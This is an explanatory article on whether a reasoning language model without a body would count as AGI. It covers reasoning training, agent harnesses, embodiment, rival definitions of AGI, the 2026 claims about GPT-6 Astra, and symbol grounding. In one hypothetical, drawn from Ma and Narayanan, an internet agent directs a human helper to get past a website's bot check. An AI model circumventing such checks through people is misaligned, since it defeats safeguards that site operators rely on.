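# Would a reasoning language model without a body count as AGI, and how much of the economy and of research could it automate?

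## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system about as capable as a human across a very wide range of tasks. The term came into common use in the early 2000s. According to *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional association IEEE, it distinguished this goal from "narrow" AI, such as a program that translates well or plays one game well but can do nothing else. Researchers have never agreed on which tasks the range must include, and they still dispute whether it must include tasks that require a body.

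That disagreement has become somewhat urgent because the most capable general systems of 2026 grew out of language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text. A language model has no body, but it can produce a proof, a contract or working software. If one reasoned as well as a person does, would it be an AGI? Could it get that far without a body to learn with? And how much of the world's paid work and research could it do? People often argue about these questions all at once, and much of the confusion comes from the words they use.

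### From predicting words to reasoning

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculating units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the network on a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. To write, the finished model produces a likely next token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats.

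A network needs some knowledge of chemistry to predict the next line of a chemistry lecture, so pre-training leaves a good deal of knowledge about the world in the weights. Developers then "post-train" the model, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters prefer.

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have further trained to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers or acts. The Safety Report illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, high up until it is ground, and dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning training immediately answered that it was a sugar cube, then justified this by saying that a sugar cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model went through the riddle line by line and considered a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle. It chose the coffee bean because being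 high up or drowned had little to do with pencils or candles. The intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, are ordinary generated text. Each step becomes part of the input from which the model computes the next, so a later step can reveal an earlier mistake.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes in unusual detail how a model can learn to reason. The researchers gave a pre-trained model problems in mathematics, coding and logic, with no human examples of worked solutions. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. A simple program checked each final answer against the known one, or ran the code against a set of tests. It rewarded the model for being correct and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.

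The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the others at the same problem. An attempt's score, which the researchers call its advantage, is A = (r − m) / s, where r is the attempt's reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and, ignoring formatting points, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the text of high-scoring attempts more likely and that of low-scoring ones less likely. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from, so the method needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

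Over 10,400 rounds of this, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers sampled many attempts and took the most common answer. The chains of thought grew from short to very long, and the model began to check its work, try second approaches and, suddenly, use the word "wait" much more often. But the text was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-argument, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek-AI therefore added human-like examples and more rounds of training for the version it named R1.

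Those scores are old now, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes reasoning training in the same way. The model generates several attempts, some outside signal is used to evaluate them, and training raises the probability of the successful ones. The signal may come from an exact check, such as a compiler or a proof checker, from a second model trained to grade, or from both. Exact checks are easiest to build in mathematics and programming, which are also the fields where reasoning models first outperformed other models.

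### How text becomes action

A language model produces text, so it can act only if someone connects its output to other software. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) defines an agent of this kind as a language model plus a "harness", the program that wraps around the model and controls how it runs. Others call the harness "scaffolding". The model generates a command, such as one to run code or query a database. The harness recognises the command, executes it, and adds the result to the model's input as text. The model then uses that result to generate its next command. If a command fails, the harness returns the error message in the same way, and the model can try a different command. An agent can use this loop to send an email, order a part or launch a simulation.

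The loop also works with software made for people, with windows and buttons. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lists 17 commands that the company's Claude models can issue, including "screenshot", "left_click" and "type", and the customer's application carries out each one. A companion page, Anthropic's *computer use*, describes the code between the model and the desktop, which translates an abstract request such as "move mouse" into an operation on a virtual desktop and then returns a new screenshot.

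Not every language model can process images such as screenshots. A text-only model takes in and produces only text, including code and commands to software. A multimodal model also processes images, and often sound. Van Duijn and colleagues use "language model" for both and distinguish them only where the difference matters, a common practice that often causes confusion. Whether a model is an agent is a separate question. A text-only model with a harness can run programs and manage files through typed commands, while a multimodal model in a plain chat window can describe a photograph but can't act on it. "A language model without a body" could therefore mean a system that handles only text, one that can also look at an X-ray, or one that can operate a computer, and how much work it could do depends on which is meant.

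As of December 2026, the leading models reason at length, take images as well as text, and operate software. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can lay out a printed circuit board in an engineering program and draft a tax return from a wage statement. Such models match or beat experts on many well-defined problems in mathematics and science, but they are less dependable on long, loosely specified work.

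### Three senses of embodiment

None of this gives a model a body. In the ordinary sense, a system is embodied if it has sensors and moving parts through which it perceives and acts on the physical world. The survey *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026) classifies both language models and image-recognition systems as "disembodied AI" because they have no physical body with which to sense and move.

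Writers on the subject use the word "embodied" much more loosely. In *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, the cognitive scientist Ziemke (2003) identifies six notions of embodiment in the literature. The broadest counts a system as embodied whenever it and its surroundings can disturb each other. This includes software, and even a granite outcrop in the Antarctic, since the wind buffets the rock and the rock deflects the wind. The strictest counts only living organisms. Three senses, partly drawn from Ziemke's list, are enough for the question about language models.

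One sense of being embodied is having a body now, as people and warehouse robots do. A language model runs on physical chips in a data centre, but Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, do not count these as a body, because the model's behaviour comes from its internal logic and is not tied to the particular hardware it runs on.

Another is having learned through a body. Ziemke's name for something close to this is historical embodiment. A person who goes blind at forty has lost a sense but keeps what it taught. The philosopher Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, takes care over exactly this point: to claim that thinking requires senses now is different from claiming that it requires having had them at some time. A text-only model fails both conditions, at least if text input does not count as a sense. Yet the people who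 wrote its training text had senses, and Chalmers allows that this gives even a pure language model an indirect sort of grounding. (Grounding is the connection between a symbol, such as the word "red", and the thing in the world that it stands for.)

The remaining sense is being able to control a body. A drone pilot, for example, steers a machine that is not part of the pilot. A harness can connect a language model to a robot arm just as it connects one to a web browser. Whether the arm then does anything useful depends on the model's skill and on the speed and quality of the connection. Ziemke considered treating connection through sensors and motors as a separate notion, but decided against it because he found it hard to say what distinguishes a motor from any other channel by which a system affects its surroundings. The same difficulty arises whenever a model acts on the world through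 somebody or something else.

### Classification, possibility and value

With the terms in place, the three questions from the beginning come apart more easily.

Whether a bodiless system that reasons as well as a human would count as AGI depends on how AGI is defined. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believes the company has reached AGI, though OpenAI itself was not officially calling Astra that. An earlier forum post, *Language models are nearly AGIs but we don't notice it*, defined AGI as a system that can make a reasonable attempt at almost any task with text in and text out, on the ground that requiring particular senses would exclude deaf and blind people. *Physical AI* (2026) reserves the term "physical AGI" for a system that combines broad reasoning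 with reliable action in the physical world. The next section compares the formal definitions.

The question of possibility is whether a system can reach human-level reasoning without a body. The answer depends on how minds and machines come to reason, not on how we define AGI. In *Toward Embodied AGI*, Wang and Sun (2025) mention two views that are easy to confuse, that a body is an essential path to AGI and that a body is part of what AGI means. Only the first yields a prediction, which is that developers who skip the body will get stuck. "Possible" can also mean either possible in principle or feasible in practice. Ma and Narayanan hold that intelligence does not require a body in principle, but they also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems that have one, because a rich and consistent digital environment is so hard to build.

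Another question, about value, is how much paid work and research such a system could do. The answer depends on what jobs consist of and on what happens to the rest of the economy when one kind of work becomes cheap. Some people include this in the definition and call a system AGI once it can replace most human labour. IEEE's overview also lists that criterion among the disputed ones.

Suppose a theoretical physicist has been paralysed from the neck down in an accident and works through a screen, an eye-tracker and two assistants. Hardly anyone would deny that she has general intelligence, though she would fail a checklist with enough manual tasks on it. Her case is little evidence that it is possible to learn physics without ever having had a body, because she has one, grew up using it, and still sees and hears. She can do some economically valuable work, such as publishing theory, refereeing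 papers and directing an experiment while her assistants handle the equipment, but she cannot staff a hospital ward or mend a boiler. A household robot that cooked and cleaned superbly but could not follow an argument would have plenty of economic value but would not count as AGI.

Ma and Narayanan imagine an arrangement like the physicist's for software. Their hypothetical agent operates on the internet, writes its own tools, and has to earn a certain sum in a fixed time. One cooperative human carries out its instructions, such as transferring money or getting past a website's check for bots, while every idea has to come from the agent. The case illustrates intelligence without a body, as they intend, but an economist would also count the human as a worker whose hours are limited and cost money.

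### Cognitive, remote and physical work

Estimates of value depend on how one classifies the work. Cognitive work is thinking, deciding and communicating, wherever it happens. Remote work is work that a person can do entirely through a computer and an internet connection. Physical work is using a body or a machine to make things, or to move or handle things or people. These categories overlap, so cognitive work is not the same as remote work, and physical work is not just whatever the other two leave out.

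Some cognitive work is done on site, and whether it can be done remotely depends partly on equipment and on how an employer divides up tasks. Suppose a nurse notices that a patient's skin has gone grey, presses on the abdomen, asks how long it has hurt, and concludes that the patient is becoming dangerously ill. Reaching that conclusion is cognitive work, but it is done on site because the nurse gathers the evidence at the bedside. Putting in a drip afterwards is physical work. A clinician in another city could have reached the same conclusion with a camera, a monitor and a colleague at the bedside to press on the abdomen.

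Remotely operated machines also blur the line between remote and physical work. Someone who drives a quarry digger from an office, by joystick and video, is doing remote work by the definition above, even though the job is to move rock. Other jobs are almost wholly cognitive but stay on site for reasons that have little to do with manual work. A primary-school teacher has to keep order in a room, and a court may require a witness to appear in person.

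The difference between cognitive and remote work affects any estimate of automation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that general-purpose AI will automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, especially in knowledge work. A model without a body can do the remote part of cognitive work itself, but it needs a person or machine on site for the rest. Counting all cognitive tasks therefore gives a larger share of the economy than counting only remote tasks, and counting only jobs that are entirely remote gives a smaller share still.

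## Which definitions of AGI would a model without a body satisfy?

Most published definitions of AGI do not require a body, but several require sight and hearing, so the answer depends on whether the model can process images and sound. We consider a text-only model that reasons as well as a human, and a multimodal version that can also see, hear and control a computer. Some definitions also require learning, long-term memory or reliability, which good reasoning does not guarantee. We assume that both versions match a person in these respects too, to isolate the effect of lacking a body and senses.

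### A typed conversation

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in 1950, decades before anyone spoke of AGI, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and must decide which is which. Turing liked the game because it draws "a fairly sharp line" between a man's physical and intellectual capacities. He did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, any more than a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

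The text-only model can pass Turing's test, and eyes would not help it, since the interrogator cannot show it anything. But it would have to imitate human weaknesses as well as strengths. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks the player to add 34,957 and 70,764. The player pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing conceded that a machine might think so differently from us that it would fail the test, so failing does not prove that a machine can't think.

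Few researchers now treat passing the Turing test as enough for AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in the Google DeepMind position paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, point out that language models already pass some versions of the test, and that passing often shows only how easy people are to fool. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a harder "Turing-AGI Test", in which the judge can design any experience and keeps it secret until the test begins. Whether a model without a body could pass would depend on the experience the judge designed.

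### Cognitive tasks and DeepMind's levels

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term AGI from 2001. Morris and colleagues summarise their definition as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. If "cognitive" means "non-physical", as Morris and colleagues read it, neither version of the model needs a robot to meet this definition.

The text-only model is a harder case, because whether it passes depends on whether perception is a cognitive task. Recognising a friend's face and following a film require no physical action, and most people can do both. If those tasks count, the text-only model fails. But we don't deny general intelligence to people who can't see or hear, and if we treat software the same way, the model passes. The definition's wording allows both readings, and Morris and colleagues criticise it as vague about which tasks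 and which people it covers.

Legg also co-wrote the DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., 2023), which tries to make the idea more precise. It classifies systems by breadth and performance. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Its performance is "Emerging" if it at least equals an unskilled human, "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are people who have the skill in question, so a model's English prose is compared with that of literate, fluent adults. In 2023 the paper listed ChatGPT as an Emerging AGI and no system at any higher general level.

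"Levels of AGI" gives two main reasons for making physical tasks optional. Most earlier definitions focused on cognitive tasks, and AI systems' physical abilities seemed to lag behind their other abilities. The paper argues that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. It accepts that a system may need a body to acquire some kinds of knowledge, which would affect how AGI is built but not its definition.

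The multimodal model would be a Competent AGI if "as well as a human" means as well as a skilled human. The text-only model might qualify too, because the level requires median performance on most cognitive tasks, and many cognitive tasks involve only words. It is hard to be sure because the paper does not specify the tasks or how many of them a system must manage to count as general, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* points out.

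### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, robots and chatbots. They therefore started with an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, rather than with a list of human tasks. They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

An agent, π, and an environment, μ, take turns sending each other symbols. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The possible actions are 0, 1 and 2, the observation is the result, and the agent earns a reward for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess 1, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent detects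 the bias and adjusts its guesses.

The agent's overall score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, and the rules cap it at 1. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight in order to favour agents that look for the simplest explanation of what they have observed.

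The formula is neutral about bodies because the agent only receives and sends symbols. Camera images, sentences and motor commands are all strings of symbols. If the agent controls a robot, the robot counts as part of the environment. AIXI, a mathematical agent devised by Hutter, gets the highest possible score and has no physical form. The agent and the environment also take turns, so a slow reasoner loses nothing, though in the physical world it would react too late to catch a falling cup.

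Legg and Hutter's definition excludes neither the text-only model nor the multimodal one, but nobody can say that either passes, because the definition sets no pass mark and there is no general method for computing Kolmogorov complexity (K). *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a purely theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Vision and hearing would raise the multimodal model's score only as far as they helped it interpret long sensory strings that the text-only model would handle badly.

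### Definitions based on work

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud about nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in almost any industrial or military operation "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". The last condition covers a person's thinking but not their physical labor. His examples ranged from running a factory to flying an aircraft. A text-only model could not do all of this, because a pilot has to watch the sky and the instruments. The multimodal model could qualify if the machinery accepted its commands and the model could react fast enough.

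OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This includes physical work, so whether the multimodal model qualifies depends on how much of the economy's valuable work can be done remotely. The model would also have to outperform people, not just match them, although one that reasoned only as well as a human might still do so by being faster or cheaper. The text-only model could do less of this work and would probably not qualify.

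Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robots, because the company shut down its robotics research in 2021. This is weak evidence of what the charter's drafters intended, since the closure came three years after the charter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoids the ambiguity in its briefing *AGI* by using the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complex projects that last months. A multimodal model that worked at an expert's level would satisfy this definition, but a text-only model would struggle with office work that involves drawings, slides and calls.

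OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also defined AGI by a threshold of $100 billion in profit. A model without a body could reach it. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object in *A Definition of AGI* that a narrow technology could too, since the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. They leave economic value out of their own definition and test mental abilities one by one.

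### Counting human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues require an AGI to equal or surpass "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide this into ten abilities using Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and an AGI must score 100%. They scored GPT-4, from 2023, at 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, at 57%.

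The appendices divide every ability into small tests, mostly worth one or two points, and often specify whether a test uses text, pictures or sound. Readers can therefore work out the highest score possible for a model that cannot see or hear.

| Ability | Points open to a text-only model | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 | Popular culture, tested partly with pictures and music (1) |
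| Reading and writing | 10 | Nothing |
| Mathematics | 10 | Nothing |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 8 | Pattern puzzles in visual form (2) |
| Working memory | 2 | Sounds (2), images and video (4), matching across senses (2) |
| Long-term memory storage | 6 | Associations between senses (2), films (1), designs (1) |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 8 | Naming pictured objects (1), rapid sketching (1) |
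| Visual processing | 0 | Everything (10) |
| Auditory processing | 0 | Everything (10) |
| Speed | 9 | Moving a mouse pointer (1) |
| **Total** | **62** | **38** |

Only 20 of the 38 missing points are for vision and hearing as separate abilities. The other 18 come from tests of memory, reasoning, knowledge and speed, including 8 from working memory.

Markers could reasonably disagree about some of these decisions. Four of the speed tests and one memory test include examples with pictures or sound, and refusing credit for all five would lower the maximum score to 57%. A lenient marker might instead award a few points for pictures that the model draws by writing code. Weak long-term memory would also limit the score. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new information, and a text-only model with the same weakness could score at most 56%, however well it reasoned.

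So the text-only model clearly fails. This is slightly awkward for the definition, because a human could fail in much the same way. Turing used the example of Helen Keller, the American author who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, to argue that a machine could be educated without eyes or legs. Keller had a university degree and would have lost most of the same points. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that their standard is the full range of abilities that well-educated adults commonly have, not the minimum for any intelligent person. But then a system could score below 100% and still have general intelligence in the ordinary sense.

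A single percentage can also mislead, because a simple average allows excellence in one ability to hide the complete absence of another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes this criticism. A score of 62% makes the text-only model look well over halfway to AGI, but two of its ten ability scores are zero. Multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root would therefore give it a score of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend reporting the whole profile. They also describe their equal weights as one reasonable choice among many. Different weights would change the 62%, but the model would still not qualify as AGI, because the definition requires parity across the full profile, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) emphasises.

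This definition tests the senses but requires no movement. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch. The closest they come to a physical task is the mouse test, which can be done with a virtual mouse because they do not assume that an AGI must be embodied. In another test, called "embodied reasoning", the system sees a picture of a suitcase and has only to say which coloured path the zip should follow. The multimodal model could therefore reach 100% if it could also speak and generate images.

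Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". This explains why they ignore muscles, but it seems inconsistent with giving a fifth of the marks to sight and hearing. The psychological theory they use doesn't require them to leave out the body either. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad human abilities in one standard version of the theory, including smell, touch and bodily movement, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same theory to measure generality and includes "Sensory/Motor" as one of its five domains. Each domain scores 0, 0.5 or 1, so a system that could see but not move would presumably lose marks there.

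### Tests that need hands

Both versions of the model would clearly fail the Total Turing Test, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed around 1990 because he thought typed conversation was too small a part of what people can do. To pass, a candidate must also deal with objects and people in the physical world in a way that a person could not distinguish from human behaviour.

A machine passes the coffee test, usually attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, if it can enter a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. It must find the kitchen, recognise an unfamiliar coffee maker, search the cupboards and handle everything without breaking it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus included a similar task, working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, among five tests for AGI he listed in 2022. The other four, which don't need a body, were to understand a film, understand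 a novel, write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and translate mathematical proofs into symbolic form.

Goertzel's robot student test requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes as human students do, and earn a degree. Taken literally, the test excludes both versions of the model. But much of the difficulty of a degree is intellectual, and the multimodal model could take one by distance learning, though not a chemistry degree with laboratory sessions.

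The forecasting site Metaculus runs two questions about when AGI will arrive, which differ in whether the system must do physical tasks. The weaker question requires a single system that can pass a typed Turing test and resolve ambiguous pronouns. The system must also score well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen. The text-only model fails because it can't see the exam or the game, but the multimodal model could pass.

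The stricter question requires a system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, and to have broad expert knowledge and strong programming ability. The system must also be able to assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions "when equipped with appropriate actuators", so it must be able to control a body but doesn't need its own. A multimodal model that had learned only to use a computer would fail, but it might pass if it could also direct a pair of robot arms. Similarly, a model could make the coffee in the coffee test by controlling somebody else's robot, though it is debatable whether the model or the combination of model and robot would then have passed.

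### The claims of September 2026

These differences began to matter in practice when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, who personally believes that the company has reached AGI, called the release the start of "the AGI era". On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that Huang had made the same declaration earlier in the year, based on the popularity of AI agents. He also had a commercial interest, since OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

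Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agreed that an undefined claim looked more like marketing than measurement. But the research firm also accused Marcus of unfairly raising his standard for AGI, because several of the ten tasks he now uses as a test are closer to tests of superintelligence.

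The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, found in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold. It therefore compared Astra's known results with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed, including Turing's game, the coffee test and the robot student test. Astra had strong results in reasoning, computer use and science, but nobody had directly evaluated it on some other proposed dimensions. Even for Turing's game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

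AGI Society also warned against adding together the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from an internal model more capable than Astra. OpenAI used Astra to formalise and check the proof, which still awaited independent scrutiny when the society wrote. Likewise, if one program writes proofs and another controls a robot body, it does not follow that either is general.

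Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. In ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says the puzzles measure only fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency. He doubts there will ever be a single test of something defined by its generality.

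Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that AGI arrived years ago, and on his view even the text-only model counts. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate. He considers language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Learning to predict text gives a model broad knowledge of the world, and people can then ask it to do an open-ended range of things. It can also use other software for tasks where it is weak.

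He acknowledges that language does not play this role in humans, since people who lose it through brain damage may still play chess or compose music. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig first made the argument in 2023. Morris and colleagues replied with the main objection to his definition, that a system must do its many tasks reliably, not just attempt them. That objection would not apply to a model that reasons as well as a human. Among the other critics Musser quotes, Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data, and Goertzel finds that Astra lacks a creative spark. Neither of them, as quoted, objects to its lack of a body.

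### Did the definition shift because robotics was hard?

According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, as reported by Scientific American, common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to manipulate objects. She says AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

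There is evidence that physical tasks have become less central to descriptions of AGI. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. DeepMind's paper mentions the slow progress of robotics in the passage that makes physical tasks optional. Even Gary Marcus, who favors demanding definitions, included kitchen work in his 2022 list but left it out of the ten tasks he later drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

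However, the dates don't show a steady retreat from physical requirements. Turing set the body aside in 1950, two decades before Minsky's prediction and long before researchers discovered how hard robotics would be. By 1988 they had a name for the difficulty, Moravec's paradox: tasks that are easy for people, such as folding laundry, tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa. Gubrud's paper came nine years later, so the term "AGI" never had an agreed physical requirement that its users could later drop. Legg and Goertzel may have concentrated on cognitive tasks partly because robots were disappointing, but they were also returning to Turing's idea. Physical requirements also kept appearing afterwards, in Wozniak's test in 2010 and in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which makes no exemption for physical work.

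Mitchell's account is more convincing for the later narrowing from cognitive tasks to tasks done at a computer. This excludes cognitive work that people do on site, such as the nurse's judgement at the bedside. Convenience may have encouraged the narrowing, but that doesn't necessarily make the new definition a bad one. It misleads people when someone announces AGI by the computer-based standard to an audience that has Minsky's in mind.

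The verdicts below assume human-level learning and memory as well as reasoning.

| Definition or test | Text-only model | With vision, hearing and computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game, 1950 | Yes, if it can imitate a person | Yes, on the same condition |
| Harnad's Total Turing Test, about 1990 | No | No |
| Gubrud, 1997 | No | Probably, if machinery accepts its commands |
| Legg and Goertzel's cognitive tasks, 2001 | Only if perception does not count | Yes |
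| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, 2007 | Not excluded, but there is no pass mark | Not excluded, but there is no pass mark |
| Wozniak's coffee test, 2010 | No | No, unless it can steer a robot |
| Goertzel's robot student test | No | No, though it could take a degree remotely |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Probably not | Depends on the share of work that is remote |
| Metaculus, weaker question | No | Yes |
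| Metaculus, stricter question | No | Only if it can control robot arms |
| "Competent AGI" in Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Possibly | Yes, at the level of skilled adults |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| METR's non-physical work | Probably not | Yes, at expert level |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | No, at most about 62% | Yes, if it can also speak and generate images |

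## Why do some researchers hold that general intelligence needs a body?

Whether a bodiless system that reasons as well as a person counts as AGI depends on the definition, but some researchers doubt that anyone can build one. They think human-level reasoning depends on having a body, or at least on having had one. Their arguments concern what words mean, how people form concepts, and the large amount of data that reaches a child's eyes.

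### The dictionary and the octopus

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more words that need defining, so the learner never finds out what anything means. Codebreakers can decipher ancient scripts, but they already know a language and have some idea what people tend to write about. Harnad thought nobody could learn a first language this way, and he added in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature would not help. A language model in pre-training is in much the same position as a learner with only that literature.

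Applied to language models, his argument is:

1. A system trained only on text can connect words only to other words.
2. A word means something to a system only if the system can connect it to the thing it stands for.
3. Therefore, words mean nothing to a system trained only on text, although people may find meaning in its output.

Harnad's solution was to ground a basic vocabulary in the senses. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes by sight, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, will recognise the first zebra they meet. The word "zebra" gets its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". A text-only model has the definition but has never seen the horses or stripes that would ground it.

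Bender and Koller (2020) argued against language models specifically in *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and talking by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. But in one scenario, described in *To Dissect an Octopus*, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. In another, A grabs some sticks to fend off an angry bear and asks for advice. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail because it has no experience of coconuts, sticks or bears.

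They make two claims, that the octopus doesn't understand and that its ignorance will eventually show. The second claim has held up badly. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. The octopus also has a harder task than a language model, because it has only overheard two people chatting, whereas a model's training text includes accounts of bear attacks and advice on surviving them.

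The claim about understanding is harder to test, because a system might give good advice about bears without knowing what a bear is. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admits that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him but denies that it understands. He thinks it relies on the sensory grounding of the people who wrote its training text. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches that text is ungrounded. By contrast, *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that language models already understand language in an elementary sense, partly because large amounts of text mirror the world.

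### How a model's internal states might refer to things

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that researchers use "grounding" for at least five different things: connecting a word to the thing it refers to, to sensations and movements, to other words, to what a conversation partner means by it, or to entries in a store of facts. They argue that only the first solves Harnad's problem, because the others just connect one representation to another.

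To show that sensory data is not enough for meaning, they imagine an implant that records everything its wearer sees, hears, feels and does from birth. Millions of people wear one, and a neural network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feeling of a kick. But it would never have touched a ball, and would have learned only from people's recordings, just as a language model learns from people's writing. If a language model lacks meaning because its data is second-hand, so does this network.

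Philosophers who work on what connects an internal state to a thing in the world generally require two conditions. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must have acquired, through learning or evolution, the function of tracking that thing. Smoke can't be wrong about fire because it has no such function. The function makes mistakes possible. For example, a nerve cell that evolved to detect edges is wrong if it fires when there is no edge.

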